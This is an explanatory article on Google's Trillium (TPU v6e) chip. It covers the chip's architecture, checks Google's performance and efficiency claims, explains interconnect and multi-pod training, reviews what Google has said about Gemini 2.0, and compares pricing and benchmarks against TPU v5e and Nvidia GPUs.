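# Google Trillium (TPU v6e): design, performance, cost and use

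## What Trillium is and how the chip works

Trillium is the sixth generation of the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a family of chips that Google designs for neural network arithmetic. Google runs its own models and services on TPUs and rents them to customers through Google Cloud, where Trillium is called TPU v6e. Google's chief executive presented the chip on 14 May 2024 at I/O, the company's yearly developer conference, and promised 4.7 times the compute per chip of the earlier TPU v5e, with delivery to cloud customers late that year (Pichai, 2024, *Google I/O 2024*). Google Cloud opened a customer preview on 30 October (Lohmeyer, 2024, *Powerful infrastructure innovations for your AI-first future*) and made the chip generally available on 11 December (Lohmeyer, 2024, *Announcing the general availability of Trillium, our sixth-generation TPU*).

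The fifth generation had two chips, the small, cheap v5e and the larger v5p, which Google built for training very big models. Trillium is the successor to v5e, and most of Google's comparisons are with that chip. Peak compute grew 4.7 times from v5e to Trillium while memory only doubled, and this mismatch explains much of what the chip does well or badly.

### Why matrix multiplication

A neural network is a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and puts out another list, in which each number is a weighted sum of all the inputs. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers the network has learned. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs has about 67 million weights, so applying it to one input list takes about 67 million multiplications and nearly as many additions. This operation multiplies a vector by a matrix. Stacking many input lists as rows makes it a multiplication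 of two matrices.

Hardware designers like matrix multiplication because the arithmetic grows faster than the data. Two square matrices with n rows each hold 2n² numbers in total, but multiplying them takes about 2n³ operations. Doubling n therefore means eight times the work on four times the data. As a result, a chip can spend its time calculating instead of waiting for data. *How to Think About TPUs*, a chapter of the online guide *How To Scale Your Model* from the team behind Google's JAX programming library, gives this as the reason TPUs are so effective.

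How far that holds depends on what the network is doing. Training sets the weights. The model processes a large batch of examples, and the software measures the error in the outputs, then works backward through the layers to calculate how to adjust each weight. A language model in training processes thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) at once because the full text is already available.

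Inference is the use of a trained model. A chatbot can process a whole prompt at once, but it has to write its reply one token at a time because each token depends on the one before. Every step uses all the weights again. According to Google Cloud's *Scale a model on TPUs*, inference also makes latency, the wait for an answer, a concern and changes what the memory has to hold. Besides the weights, the chips must keep a key-value cache for every conversation, which stores intermediate results for all its earlier tokens so that the model doesn't have to recompute them.

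### From the host to the multipliers

The chip receives work from a host, an ordinary server with its own processor and memory. Eight Trillium chips share a host, and Google Cloud's *TPU v6e* lists a separate PCIe Gen5 connection for each. *How To Scale Your Model* puts that connection at 32 GB per second. At that speed, filling the chip's own 32 GB of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) takes about a second, whereas the chip can read all of it in about 20 milliseconds. A model's weights therefore normally stay in HBM, which sits beside the chip's processor.

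Data move from HBM into vector memory (VMEM), a far smaller and faster store on the chip itself. *E3J* (2026), a paper on software for neural networks with built-in geometric symmetry, puts Trillium's VMEM at about 128 MiB. The compiler, the program that translates a model's code into chip instructions, controls which data VMEM holds, whereas many processors have caches that manage this automatically. Because the multipliers sit idle if data arrive too slowly, the compiler schedules transfers so that the next chunk arrives while the chip works on the current one.

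VMEM is part of Trillium's single TensorCore, the block that does nearly all the computing. The TensorCore's scalar unit reads the instructions and passes work to the other units. Two matrix-multiply units (MXUs) do most of the arithmetic. A vector unit, with 128 lanes of 8 positions each, handles the steps between multiplications, such as the simple nonlinear functions that a layer applies to its outputs. Two cross-lane units move numbers between lanes.

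The chip also has two SparseCores, separate from the TensorCore, that handle embedding tables. An embedding is a short list of numbers that represents one item, such as a video or a user, and a recommendation model may store many millions of them in a table, one per row. To predict whether a user will like a video, the model fetches a few rows from scattered places in the table and combines them. This takes little multiplication, so an MXU would spend its time waiting for data from memory. Google Cloud's *TPU machines in accelerator-optimized machine family* describes SparseCores as processors for this kind of sparse operation.

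SparseCores typically take up about 5% of a TPU's area and use about 5% of its power, according to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Google's own chip designers. Embedding-heavy recommendation models fell from 61% of Google's TPU workload in 2016 to about 25% in 2022. As their share shrank, Google gave the SparseCores other work, including combining results from many chips.

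### How a grid of multipliers works

An MXU is a systolic array, a grid of identical cells through which data move in step with the chip's clock. Each cell holds one weight. On every tick, it multiplies that weight by the input from the left, adds the partial sum from above, and sends the new sum down and the input to the right.

In a grid of two rows and two columns, for example, the top row might hold the weights 1 and 2 and the bottom row 3 and 4. Two input lists, (5, 6) and (7, 8), pass through the grid. The first number of each list enters the top row, and the second enters the bottom row one tick later.

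| Tick | Top left (weight 1) | Top right (weight 2) | Bottom left (weight 3) | Bottom right (weight 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5×1 = 5 | | | |
| 2 | 7×1 = 7 | 5×2 = 10 | 5 + 6×3 = **23** | |
| 3 | | 7×2 = 14 | 7 + 8×3 = **31** | 10 + 6×4 = **34** |
| 4 | | | | 14 + 8×4 = **46** |

The finished sums, (23, 34) for the first list and (31, 46) for the second, come out of the bottom of the grid and together form the matrix product. The blank cells show idle time while the grid starts up and winds down. With a long stream of input lists, nearly every cell works on nearly every tick, and the grid can load new weights without emptying first.

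An ordinary processor spends most of the energy of a matrix multiplication on control logic and on moving numbers in and out of nearby storage. A grid 256 cells wide saves energy because the chip fetches an input once and uses it 256 times as it crosses the row. Jouppi (2025), in *Architectures for the AI Era*, estimated that a 256×256 array reuses fetched data more than 100 times and cuts the energy overhead per calculation more than tenfold.

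Trillium's MXUs are 256×256 grids, while v5e's are 128×128. A 128×128 weight matrix fills a v5e unit but only a quarter of a Trillium unit, and the rest does no useful work. Models with large layers can fill the bigger grid, but software tuned for the older one may not.

### The 4.7x claim

Chip makers state peak speed in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations on fractional numbers a chip can do per second. A TFLOP/s is a trillion FLOP/s. The usual format for comparing chips is bf16, which stores each number in 16 bits. The figures for the older chips come from Google Cloud's *TPU v5e* and *TPU v5p*.

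| Chip | bf16 peak (TFLOP/s) | HBM capacity | HBM bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v5e | 197 | 16 GB | 819 |
| TPU v5p | 459 | 95 GiB | 2,765 |
| Trillium (TPU v6e) | 918 | 32 GB | 1,638 |

Google Cloud now rounds the v5e bandwidth to 800. The more exact figure, 819, comes from Google's November 2024 documentation, which the Japanese hardware blog Vengineer (2024) copied at the time.

The headline claim divides Trillium's theoretical peak of 918 teraflops by v5e's 197, which gives 4.66, and is not a measured speedup. The ratio is the same in int8, an 8-bit format for whole numbers. Trillium's peak is exactly twice v5p's, but it has about a third of v5p's memory capacity and 59% of its memory bandwidth. Comparing Trillium with v5e is fair in one sense, since both are single-core chips that Google groups in pods of 256. But it is more flattering than comparing it with v5p, and it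 led SiliconANGLE's *Google Cloud unveils the Trillium TPU, its most powerful AI processor* (2024) to call v5e Google's most powerful chip at the time, when v5p was more powerful.

SiliconANGLE also reported that Google attributed the gain to larger MXUs and a higher clock speed, but the published specifications imply a clock speed that is hard to believe. Each cell does one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle, so a 128×128 grid does 32,768 operations per cycle, the same figure that Jouppi and colleagues give. The four grids of a v5e do 131,072, so they need an unremarkable 1.5 GHz clock to reach 197 TFLOP/s. Trillium's two 256×256 grids do 262,144, so they would need 3.5 GHz to reach 918 TFLOP/s. The same calculation gives clock speeds between 0.7 and 1.75 GHz for the training TPUs from v2 to v5p.

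The published figures seem to be off by a factor of two. The documentation that Vengineer quoted in November 2024 listed four MXUs per Trillium chip, which would give a clock of 1.75 GHz, about 1.17 times that of v5e and identical to that of v5p. Google Cloud has since changed the count to two, and *E3J* also gives two. An error on one web page would not easily explain the discrepancy, because the figures for Trillium's successor, Ironwood, show the same pattern. Jouppi and colleagues list four 256×256 units for Ironwood and a peak of 2,307 TFLOP/s, which would need a clock of 4.4 GHz.

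Before Google disclosed the grid size, The Next Platform's *Lots Of Questions On Google’s “Trillium” TPU v6, A Few Answers* guessed that the company might have returned to 256×256 and found a way to "double pump" it, meaning to run two operations per tick instead of the usual one. Either that or a change in what Google counts as one MXU would fit the numbers, but Google has published neither a clock speed nor an explanation. In both cases the chip does four times as much per tick as v5e at a slightly faster clock, so the multipliers account for most of the 4.7-fold increase.

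### The 67% claim

Google says Trillium is "over 67% more energy-efficient" than v5e (McHugh-Johnson, 2024, *100 things we announced at I/O 2024*). A Google slide on data-center emissions lists this claim under kilowatt-hours per operation, so it refers to the energy used for a given amount of arithmetic and does not mean that the chip draws less power. xpu.pub's *Google Trillium Blooms, Promising AI Efficiency and Speed* pointed out that 4.7 times the performance at 67% better efficiency implies a hotter chip. If both numbers refer to peak operation, Trillium draws about 2.8 times as much power as v5e.

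Google does not say how many watts Trillium uses. The Next Platform complained in 2024 that Google had not disclosed maximum and idle wattage, chip size or manufacturing process for recent TPUs, and Google Cloud's specification table for Trillium still has no power figure. Google also has not explained how it calculated the 67% efficiency figure. When Jouppi and colleagues compare other TPU generations, they divide peak performance by the chip's rated heat output, but they concede that measured performance and measured power would be better.

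Some measured data exist, though they also come from Google. *AI infrastructure efficiency* (Huang and Patterson, 2026) used power readings from the company's TPU fleet to estimate greenhouse-gas emissions per operation actually carried out, including emissions from manufacturing. In January 2026 a billion billion operations produced 228 grams of CO2-equivalent on v5e and 125 grams on Trillium, so Trillium carried out 82% more operations per gram. That is close to the claim, but the advantage depends heavily on how busy the chips are. Fifteen months earlier, based on the reductions the paper reports, the figures were about 400 and 156 grams, a gap of more than 150%. The gap narrowed mainly because Google raised the average utilization of its v5e chips by 72%.

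### When memory sets the pace

A chip's compute-to-bandwidth ratio is its peak arithmetic rate divided by its memory bandwidth, which gives the number of operations it can do in the time it takes to read one byte from HBM. Trillium can do 918 trillion operations per second and read 1.638 trillion bytes per second, so its ratio is about 560, compared with 240 for v5e and 166 for v5p. A program that does fewer operations per byte than the chip's ratio leaves multipliers idle.

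Text generation is such a program. Take a layer with D inputs and F outputs. In bf16 each weight occupies two bytes, so reading the layer means moving 2DF bytes. Producing one token for one user takes a multiplication and an addition per weight, which makes 2DF operations. That is one operation per byte, on a chip that could do 560. The remedy is to serve many users together. If the chip generates tokens for B sequences at once, it reads the weights once and uses them B times:

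operations per byte = 2BDF / 2DF = B

So Trillium must process about 560 sequences together before arithmetic, rather than memory, limits its speed, compared with 240 on v5e. The true threshold is somewhat higher because the chip also has to move the layer's inputs and outputs. For a 4,096 by 16,384 matrix, it is about 675 sequences on Trillium. Switching everything to int8 leaves the threshold at 560, because it halves the bytes per weight but also doubles the peak arithmetic rate.

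Training passes the threshold easily because every token in a batch uses the same weights and a batch holds thousands of tokens. Processing a long prompt also passes it, as do image generators that work on the whole picture at every step. When the preview opened, Lohmeyer presented the high ratio as a strength for "a wide range of model architectures across training and inference", and singled out large image models. The ratio does suit those models, but it is a weakness for a chatbot with few simultaneous users. It is therefore odd that Jouppi and colleagues leave Trillium out of their history of training TPUs, saying it "is focussed on inference", especially as Google had used it to train Gemini 2.0.

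A model with 70 billion parameters, the size of Meta's Llama 2 70B, shows what this means in practice. In bf16 its weights take up 140 GB. Four Trillium chips hold 128 GB, which is too little, and the next slice (the group of connected chips that a customer rents) has eight chips and 256 GB. Spread evenly, the weights come to 17.5 GB per chip. VMEM holds less than 1% of that, so the chip has to read the weights from HBM again at every step:

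17.5 GB / 1,638 GB per second = 10.7 milliseconds

Each generation step takes at least 10.7 milliseconds, so a single user gets at most about 94 tokens per second. The arithmetic for that user takes 0.02 milliseconds, so the MXUs are idle more than 99% of the time. With 560 users, the arithmetic also takes 10.7 milliseconds, and the whole slice can generate at most about 52,000 tokens per second. How To Scale Your Model does the same kind of calculation for an older TPU and notes that real systems come close to the lower bound on step time when the batch is small.

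With 560 users, the 116 GB left after storing the weights allows about 200 MB per user for key-value caches. The chips have to read these caches as well as the weights at every step. If the caches fill the remaining space, reading all of memory takes 19.5 milliseconds, compared with 10.7 for the arithmetic, so memory bandwidth is again the bottleneck.

The model needs sixteen v5e chips, which have the same minimum time as eight Trillium chips, 10.7 milliseconds. The eight Trillium chips have 2.3 times the peak arithmetic speed of the sixteen v5e chips, but a lone user would notice no difference in response time. Four v5p chips, the smallest v5p slice on offer, take 12.7 milliseconds. They have a quarter of the peak arithmetic speed of the eight Trillium chips and roughly twice as much room for caches.

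## How Trillium chips are joined, and the training of Gemini 2.0

The eight chips in that last example must exchange results at nearly every layer of the model to act as one machine. A training run may need thousands of chips, which can't all be linked directly, so Google connects them in stages. Eight chips share a host, 32 hosts make up a pod of 256 chips, and a data center network called Jupiter joins the pods. A chip has 1/32 as much bandwidth to other pods as it has within its own, so the software has to limit how much data it sends between pods.

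### The pod

Chips in a pod exchange data over the inter-chip interconnect (ICI), a set of direct links that bypass the hosts. The 256 chips form a grid of 16 rows and 16 columns, and each chip links to four others. Chips inside the grid link to the four chips around them. Chips on the right edge link to the left edge of the same row, and chips at the top link to the bottom of the same column, so every row and column is a ring. This layout, called a 2D torus, reduces the greatest distance between any two chips from 30 links in a plain grid to 16.

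Each link carries 100 GB per second in each direction, according to How To Scale Your Model. A chip can therefore send 400 GB per second over its four links while receiving the same amount. Google Cloud adds the two directions together and lists the bandwidth as 800 GB per second.

A network's bisection bandwidth is the rate at which one half of it can send data to the other. Cutting the pod down the middle splits all 16 rows. Because each row is a ring, the cut severs two links per row, one in the middle and one that wraps around:

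16 rows × 2 links × 100 GB/s = 3,200 GB/s, or 3.2 TB/s

Google Cloud publishes the same figure. The same calculation also matches the published figure for TPU v2, a 2017 chip that was also connected in a 256-chip torus. Its links ran at 62 GB/s, and Jouppi and colleagues list a bisection bandwidth of 1,984 GB/s. Between v2 and Trillium, peak compute per chip rose twentyfold, but the pod's bisection bandwidth rose by only 61%.

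Link speed doubled from v5e to Trillium while compute rose 4.7 times, a milder version of the same imbalance. According to *Customizing model configs for TPUs*, a guide to MaxText, Google's open-source library for training language models, a Trillium chip has to do about 5,100 operations for every byte it exchanges along one dimension of the torus to keep its multipliers busy, compared with 2,550 on v5p. Software can lower Trillium's figure to 2,550 by using the rings in both dimensions at once, but only a full pod has both.

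A customer who rents a smaller slice loses the wraparound links in any direction shorter than 16 chips, which typically doubles communication time. On a single host, Sail Research measured an all-gather, in which every chip collects the pieces of a matrix that the others hold. Trillium reached about 180 GB/s, close to the 200 GB/s that two links can deliver. A server with eight Nvidia H100 chips, all connected to one another, reached about 400 GB/s.

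### Between pods

ICI connects at most 256 chips, which make up one pod. Traffic to another pod goes from the chip to its host, across the Jupiter network to a second host, and from there to the receiving chip. The eight chips on each host share four network connections of 200 gigabits per second, or 100 GB/s in total.

| Connection | One-way bandwidth per chip | Time to move 32 GB |
|---|---|---|
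| High-bandwidth memory | 1,638 GB/s | 0.02 s |
| ICI, all four links | 400 GB/s | 0.08 s |
| PCIe link to the host | 32 GB/s | 1 s |
| Share of the data center network | 12.5 GB/s | 2.6 s |

Google's Multislice software runs one training job across many slices or pods by matching each kind of traffic to a suitable network. Methods of dividing a model that need communication at every layer should use ICI. Tensor parallelism is one such method, in which several chips each do part of one matrix multiplication and then combine the results. Another is fully sharded data parallelism, in which each chip stores a fraction of the weights and collects the rest just before it needs them.

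Between pods, Multislice normally uses plain data parallelism. Every pod holds a complete copy of the model and works on different examples. Once per step, the pods average their gradients, the adjustments each has calculated for the weights, so all copies change in the same way. The XLA compiler generates the code for this exchange and overlaps the transfers with computation, so developers don't have to program it themselves. Google Cloud's *Cloud TPU Multislice Overview* advises them never to use tensor parallelism between slices. One request can cover up to 256 slices, which would be 65,536 Trillium chips if every slice were a full pod.

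Google trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Gemma, one of its small open models, on 16 pods of v5e chips, according to *Gemma* (2024). A v5e pod has the same 16×16 torus as a Trillium pod. Each pod held 16 copies of the model, with each copy split across 16 chips, and the pods combined their results over the data center network.

A rough calculation shows why the slow network is good enough. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, leaving aside the attention layers' extra work. In bf16 the gradients occupy two bytes per parameter, and averaging them over many pods means that each pod sends roughly twice that amount. A pod's hosts can together send 3.2 TB per second, and its chips can do 234.9 quadrillion operations per second. For a model with N parameters and T tokens per pod in each step, the two times are equal when:

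4N / (3.2 × 10¹²) = 6NT / (2.349 × 10¹⁷), so T ≈ 49,000

If each pod processes more than about 49,000 tokens per step, or twelve sequences of 4,096 tokens, the arithmetic takes longer than the gradient exchange, so the exchange can run alongside it without adding time. This threshold doesn't depend on the size of the model, because both times grow in proportion to it. Gradients in a 32-bit format would double the threshold.

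The threshold for v5e is about 42,000 tokens, slightly lower than Trillium's. *Google Cloud demonstrates the world's largest distributed training job* (Anantharaman, 2023) gives network figures for v5e that imply 6.4 terabits per second per pod, compared with 25.6 for Trillium. Google therefore quadrupled the bandwidth between pods, nearly matching the growth in compute, but only doubled memory and ICI bandwidth. This makes Trillium fairly balanced for data-parallel training across many pods.

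### Borrowing the host's memory

Memory is tighter. Anantharaman counts three four-byte numbers per parameter for the weights and the optimizer, the part of the training software that tracks past adjustments. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, that comes to 4.9 TB, while a whole Trillium pod has 8.2 TB of HBM. This leaves 13 GB per chip for the gradients and the activations, the intermediate outputs that training needs again when it works backward through the layers. If the activations don't fit, the software can discard them and recalculate them later, which takes more arithmetic.

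Host offloading stores some of this data in the host's ordinary memory instead. A Trillium host has 1,536 GiB, three times as much as a v5e host and about six times the HBM of its eight chips. Because the PCIe link is so slow, offloading works best for data that the chip won't need for a while.

Lohmeyer reports that host offloading improved performance on Llama 3.1 405B by over 50%, measured in model FLOPs utilization (MFU). MFU is the share of peak arithmetic used for operations the model itself requires, so it excludes recalculation. The gain is presumably relative, so a rise from 30% to more than 45% would count. Google gave neither the starting utilization nor the number of chips. If the model barely fitted without offloading, the baseline was poor and the percentage would overstate the benefit of offloading.

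### The scaling tests

Scaling efficiency compares the speedup from adding chips with a perfectly proportional one. Lohmeyer published these results for Trillium, and the last column follows from them:

| Model | Baseline | Larger run | Efficiency | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B | 4 pods | 12 pods (3,072 chips) | 99% | 2.97× with 3× the chips |
| GPT-3 175B | 4 pods | 24 pods (6,144 chips) | 94% | 5.64× with 6× the chips |
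| GPT-3 175B | 1 pod | 24 pods (6,144 chips) | over 90% | over 21.6× with 24× the chips |
| Llama 2 70B | 4 pods | 36 pods (9,216 chips) | 99% | 8.91× with 9× the chips |

The choice of baseline matters because a four-pod run already includes the overhead of communicating over the data center network. Only a comparison with a single pod captures the efficiency lost by leaving ICI. Google gave no exact number for that comparison, only "over 90%", which is still good. Combined with the 94%, it means that going from one pod to four reduced efficiency by at most about 4%.

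Lohmeyer labels a chart comparing Trillium with v5p as weak scaling, meaning that the work per chip stays constant as the system grows, so twelve pods process three times as many examples per step as four. Strong scaling, where more chips divide a fixed amount of work, is harder because each chip has less arithmetic to overlap with communication. Nvidia GPUs can also achieve near-perfect weak scaling. Microsoft measured 99.8% efficiency when it went from 7,168 to 8,192 of them, though that was a much smaller increase than Google's. Weak scaling does not measure how much the model learns from each example when the batches get bigger.

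MLPerf Training, a benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons, measures how long a system takes to reach a set level of quality. Google entered Trillium in the November 2024 round as a preview system, a category for hardware not yet on general sale. Blocks and Files' *AI processing speeds continue to improve in MLPerf Training* quotes the analyst Karl Freund, who counted four Trillium results on 512 to 3,072 chips. That range therefore includes the size of the 12-pod GPT-3 run but not the 24-pod run. The Llama 2 figures come from Google's own benchmark.

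Even the submitted results are too imprecise to distinguish 99% from 95% reliably. MLCommons' *MLPerf Training Benchmark Suite Results* puts the remaining variation in language benchmarks very roughly at plus or minus 5%. Lohmeyer also described Trillium's scaling as significantly better than that of earlier generations. xpu.pub (2024) found good scaling on both Trillium and v5p in the same MLPerf round, with training time falling roughly in proportion as chips were added.

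### A hundred thousand chips

At launch, Google advertised a deployment of more than 100,000 Trillium chips on one Jupiter fabric, with 13 petabits per second of bisection bandwidth. This roughly matches the 91 exaflops per cluster that Lohmeyer had announced in October, which would take about 99,000 chips, or 387 pods.

The network has more than enough capacity for 100,000 chips. If half of them sent data at the full speed of their hosts' connections, they would produce 5 petabits per second. The hosts' connections are therefore more likely to limit traffic between pods than the middle of the network is, unless other machines use much of the network's capacity.

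These are figures for capacity, as is Google's further claim that a single job could spread over "hundreds of thousands of accelerators". The largest Trillium run in the launch results used 9,216 chips, less than a tenth of the advertised fabric. (Ironwood, the next generation, fits that many into one pod.)

In November 2023 Google ran a much bigger language-model training job on v5e, using 50,944 chips in 199 pods. Anantharaman describes problems with it that bandwidth figures don't measure. For example, loading a saved 128-billion-parameter model separately into every pod would have taken about 40 minutes, because all the pods had to read from the same storage. Google changed the software so that one pod reads the file and passes it to the others, which should take about 16 seconds. With 8-bit arithmetic the cluster achieved 5.32 quintillion operations per second, roughly a quarter of its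 theoretical peak, before Google had done much to optimize the software.

### What Google has said about Gemini 2.0

Google released the first model of its Gemini 2.0 family, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, on the day Trillium became generally available. Lohmeyer wrote that Google "used Trillium TPUs to train the new Gemini 2.0". In *Introducing Gemini 2.0*, Pichai wrote that "TPUs powered 100% of Gemini 2.0 training and inference". He named Trillium as an example of the hardware behind the model, but the 100% refers to TPUs of all kinds. By his account, Google used no Nvidia chips but may also have used older TPUs. Google's model card for Gemini 2.0 Flash mentions only TPUs and doesn't specify the generation.

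Google has not disclosed how many Trillium chips it used to train Gemini 2.0, for how long, or in how many pods and data centers. It also hasn't said whether Trillium handled the main training run, the later fine-tuning or both, or whether every model in the family trained on it. Google has mixed TPU generations before. *Gemini* (2023) reports that it trained the first Gemini models on both TPU v4 and v5e, depending on a model's size and configuration. The only clue to timing is that the data for Gemini 2.0's main training run end in June 2024, so much of the work probably took place in the second half of that year, when Google already had Trillium chips.

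*Gemini 2.5* (2025), the technical report on the next models, states that "this model family is the first to be trained on TPUv5p", using several pods of 8,960 chips in multiple data centers. It is unclear whether "this model family" includes Gemini 2.0. The report's opening defines a "Gemini 2.X model family" that includes Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite, but elsewhere the report refers to the "Gemini 2.5 family".

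If the sentence covers only Gemini 2.5, it supports Lohmeyer's account. Gemini 2.5 would be the first family trained on v5p, so Google must have trained 2.0 on other chips, which leaves Trillium and older TPUs. If the sentence covers all the 2.X models, Google trained Gemini 2.0 at least partly on v5p, and Lohmeyer's statement holds only if Google used Trillium for another part of the training. The first reading seems more likely, because the passage describes a single run, and Jouppi and colleagues, who also work at Google, link the v5p run to Gemini 2.5 alone.

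On either reading, Google chose v5p for its stronger 2.5 models even though their training data run to January 2025, when Trillium was already on sale. Google hasn't said why, and the choice doesn't show that Trillium is unfit for large training runs. Google may have had more v5p chips free, or it may have wanted v5p's larger pods. A v5p pod has 35 times as many chips as a Trillium pod and more than 100 times the memory, all connected by ICI. Gemini 2.5 can make good use of that memory because it is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few specialized parts of a large network.

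## What Trillium costs and how it performs in tests

Google rents TPUs by the chip-hour. Google Cloud's *Cloud Tensor Processing Units (TPUs)* listed these starting prices in April 2026. The last two columns show the on-demand price divided by each chip's specifications.

| Chip | On demand | 1-year commitment | 3-year commitment | Hourly price per 1,000 TFLOP/s of bf16 peak | Hourly price per TB/s of HBM bandwidth |
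|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v5e | $1.20 | $0.84 | $0.54 | $6.09 | $1.47 |
| TPU v5p | $4.20 | $2.94 | $1.89 | $9.15 | $1.52 |
| Trillium | $2.70 | $1.89 | $1.22 | $2.94 | $1.65 |

Trillium is by far the cheapest of the three for arithmetic and the most expensive for memory bandwidth. It costs 2.25 times as much as v5e, so it saves money only on programs that run more than 2.25 times as fast on Trillium as on v5e. Committed-use discounts hardly change that price ratio.

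Prices vary by location. In Amsterdam a Trillium chip costs $2.97 an hour on demand, according to heise online's *KI-Chips*, about 1.9 times the $1.56 that Pazienza (2026) gives for v5e in the same region in *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction*. In a Tokyo zone, Kishnani, Goel and colleagues (2026) paid $21.52 an hour for eight Trillium chips, or $2.69 each, in *Fine-Tuning and Serving Gemma 4 31B on Google Cloud TPU*. Customers who can wait for available capacity pay half the US on-demand price through Flex-start. In September 2026 Google Cloud's Flex-start prices were $1.35 an hour for a Trillium chip and $0.60 for a v5e chip.

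### Google's claims against v5e

At launch, Lohmeyer published Trillium's speedups over v5e for several kinds of work. Trillium's US price is 2.25 times v5e's, so dividing 2.25 by each speedup gives Trillium's cost for the same work as a multiple of v5e's.

| Workload | Speedup over v5e | Cost compared with v5e |
|---|---|---|
| Training dense language models | up to 4× | up to 44% less |
| Training mixture-of-experts models | up to 3.8× | up to 41% less |
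| Stable Diffusion XL, all requests available at the start | 3.1× | 27% less |
| Stable Diffusion XL, requests arriving over time | 2.9× | 22% less |
| Llama 2 70B, generating text | nearly 2× | at least 12% more |

The speedups are consistent with the chip's high compute-to-bandwidth ratio. Training sped up by nearly as much as peak arithmetic, which rose 4.7-fold, and text generation by about as much as memory bandwidth. The speedup for Stable Diffusion XL, an image generator, falls in between. Google doesn't explain why, but some steps of image generation are probably limited by memory, and some matrices may be too small to fill the larger grid of multipliers.

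Google itself advertised the savings of 27% and 22% per thousand images. The calculation matches both figures to the nearest percentage point, so Google evidently used on-demand list prices. Google published no such figure for Llama 2 70B, for which each token costs more on Trillium than on v5e at those list prices. At the Amsterdam prices, the two chips would cost about the same per token.

In its launch post, Google also claimed up to 1.4 times the inference performance per dollar. That figure comes from the image result, since 3.1 divided by the price ratio of 2.25 is 1.38, so it isn't useful to a company running a chatbot.

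For training, Google claimed up to 2.1 times the performance per dollar of v5e. This is harder to reproduce, because a fourfold speedup gives only 1.8 times. Reaching 2.1 would take a speedup of 4.7, which is the ratio of the two chips' theoretical peaks. Google may have divided peak speed by price, or it may have had a better result on Llama 3.1 405B, which Lohmeyer mentions in the cost claim but not in the speedups over v5e. The larger figure in the post, 2.5 times, compares Trillium with v5p. It requires Trillium to train 1.6 times as fast as v5p, which is plausible because its peak is twice as high.

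### Predicting protein structures

In an outside comparison of Trillium and v5e, Pazienza ran AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins and the molecules bound to them, on one chip at a time. For the largest proteins in the main study, a prediction took a median of 167 seconds on Trillium and 222 on v5e, so Trillium was 1.33 times as fast.

Compilation accounted for 63 seconds of Trillium's run time and 40 seconds of v5e's. Excluding compilation, Trillium was about 1.75 times as fast as v5e, but it needed to be 1.9 times as fast to match v5e's cost at European prices. When eight proteins shared one compilation, a structure cost $0.124 on Trillium, 26% more than the $0.098 on v5e. The difference would be about 50% at US prices. For the smallest proteins, the two chips took nearly the same time, 43 and 45 seconds, because compilation took up most of both runs.

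Pazienza did not investigate why the newer chip gained so little. One possible reason is that AlphaFold 3 keeps 128 numbers for each pair of building blocks in a protein, which suits v5e's 128×128 grids but may leave much of Trillium's 256×256 grids idle. Trillium's doubled memory let it handle inputs of up to 2,048 tokens (here mostly amino acids), compared with 1,536 on v5e.

Nvidia's L4, a small GPU, was the cheapest option at $0.081 per structure with AlphaFold 3's default GPU code. An H100 needed only 103 seconds but cost $0.326. That cost is probably too high, because Pazienza ran the H100 with more portable code, which doubled the cost on the L4. The cost figures come from only eight proteins, and Google paid for the computing with cloud credits.

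He mainly wanted to know whether the choice of chip changes the answer. AlphaFold 3 produces five structures and returns the one it scores highest. Moving from v5e to Trillium changed which structure scored highest in 54 of 300 predictions, although the program, inputs and random seeds were the same. Tiny rounding differences can reverse the order of two structures with nearly equal scores. The structures barely differed between chips, and repeating a prediction on the same type of TPU always gave an identical result.

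### Three tests against GPUs

The independent benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested Trillium with Llama 3.3 70B. As its *System Load Test (AA-SLT) Methodology* describes, the firm keeps a fixed number of queries running for three minutes, then raises the number and repeats until total output stops growing. Each query has 1,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. To calculate cost, the firm divides the rental price by the throughput a system sustains while each user receives 30 tokens per second.

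Before Ironwood was widely available, Sergey Diakov reported on the news site Aigazine that a million tokens cost $5.13 on Trillium, $2.24 on AMD's MI300X and $1.06 on Nvidia's H100. He doesn't give the rental price of an H100 or the number format each system used, and both could change the result considerably. Trillium ran only this one model because vLLM, the open-source program that served it, did not yet support the others on TPUs.

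The Trillium figure is poor even relative to the chip's own specifications. At $2.70 an hour, it implies about 146 tokens per second per chip, counting input and output. At that rate, eight chips would serve roughly 20 conversations at once at the target speed. Yet after storing the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model in bf16, eight chips have room for the caches of about 175 such conversations, and they can read all their memory 51 times a second. Memory therefore explains little of the result, and the likelier causes are immature software and the time chips spend exchanging data.

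A second test had similar results. In *TPU vs GPU*, Ronan served Google's Gemma 3 27B with vLLM on eight Trillium chips and on two H100s, using about 5,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. With eight simultaneous requests, a million tokens cost $2.85 on Trillium and $0.74 on the H100s. Replies began slightly sooner on Trillium, after 0.79 seconds compared with 0.9 on the H100s.

Kishnani and colleagues reached a much more favorable conclusion with a newer model, Gemma 4 31B. They also compared eight Trillium chips with two H100s, because the two systems cost nearly the same on Google Cloud. The delays in the table are median waits for the first token. Those in the first row were measured with all requests sent at once, and the others with four requests sent per second.

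| Input / output tokens | Peak output, 8 Trillium | Peak output, 2 H100 | Delay, 8 Trillium | Delay, 2 H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 / 256 | 1,403 tokens/s | 1,490 tokens/s | 45 ms | 51 ms |
| 1,024 / 512 | 1,404 tokens/s | 1,387 tokens/s | 49 ms | 58 ms |
| 4,096 / 512 | 1,206 tokens/s | 728 tokens/s | 61 ms | 1,443 ms |
| 8,192 / 512 | 482 tokens/s | 449 tokens/s | 1,013 ms | 7,202 ms |
| about 16,000 / 512 | 474 tokens/s | 326 tokens/s | 62 ms | 99 ms |

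Eight Trillium chips and two H100s perform about equally on short inputs. At 4,096 input tokens, the Trillium system produces 66% more output, at $4.95 per million output tokens compared with $8.44 for the H100s. An advantage on long inputs makes sense because processing a prompt is mostly arithmetic, and the eight Trillium chips have about 3.7 times the peak compute of the two H100s.

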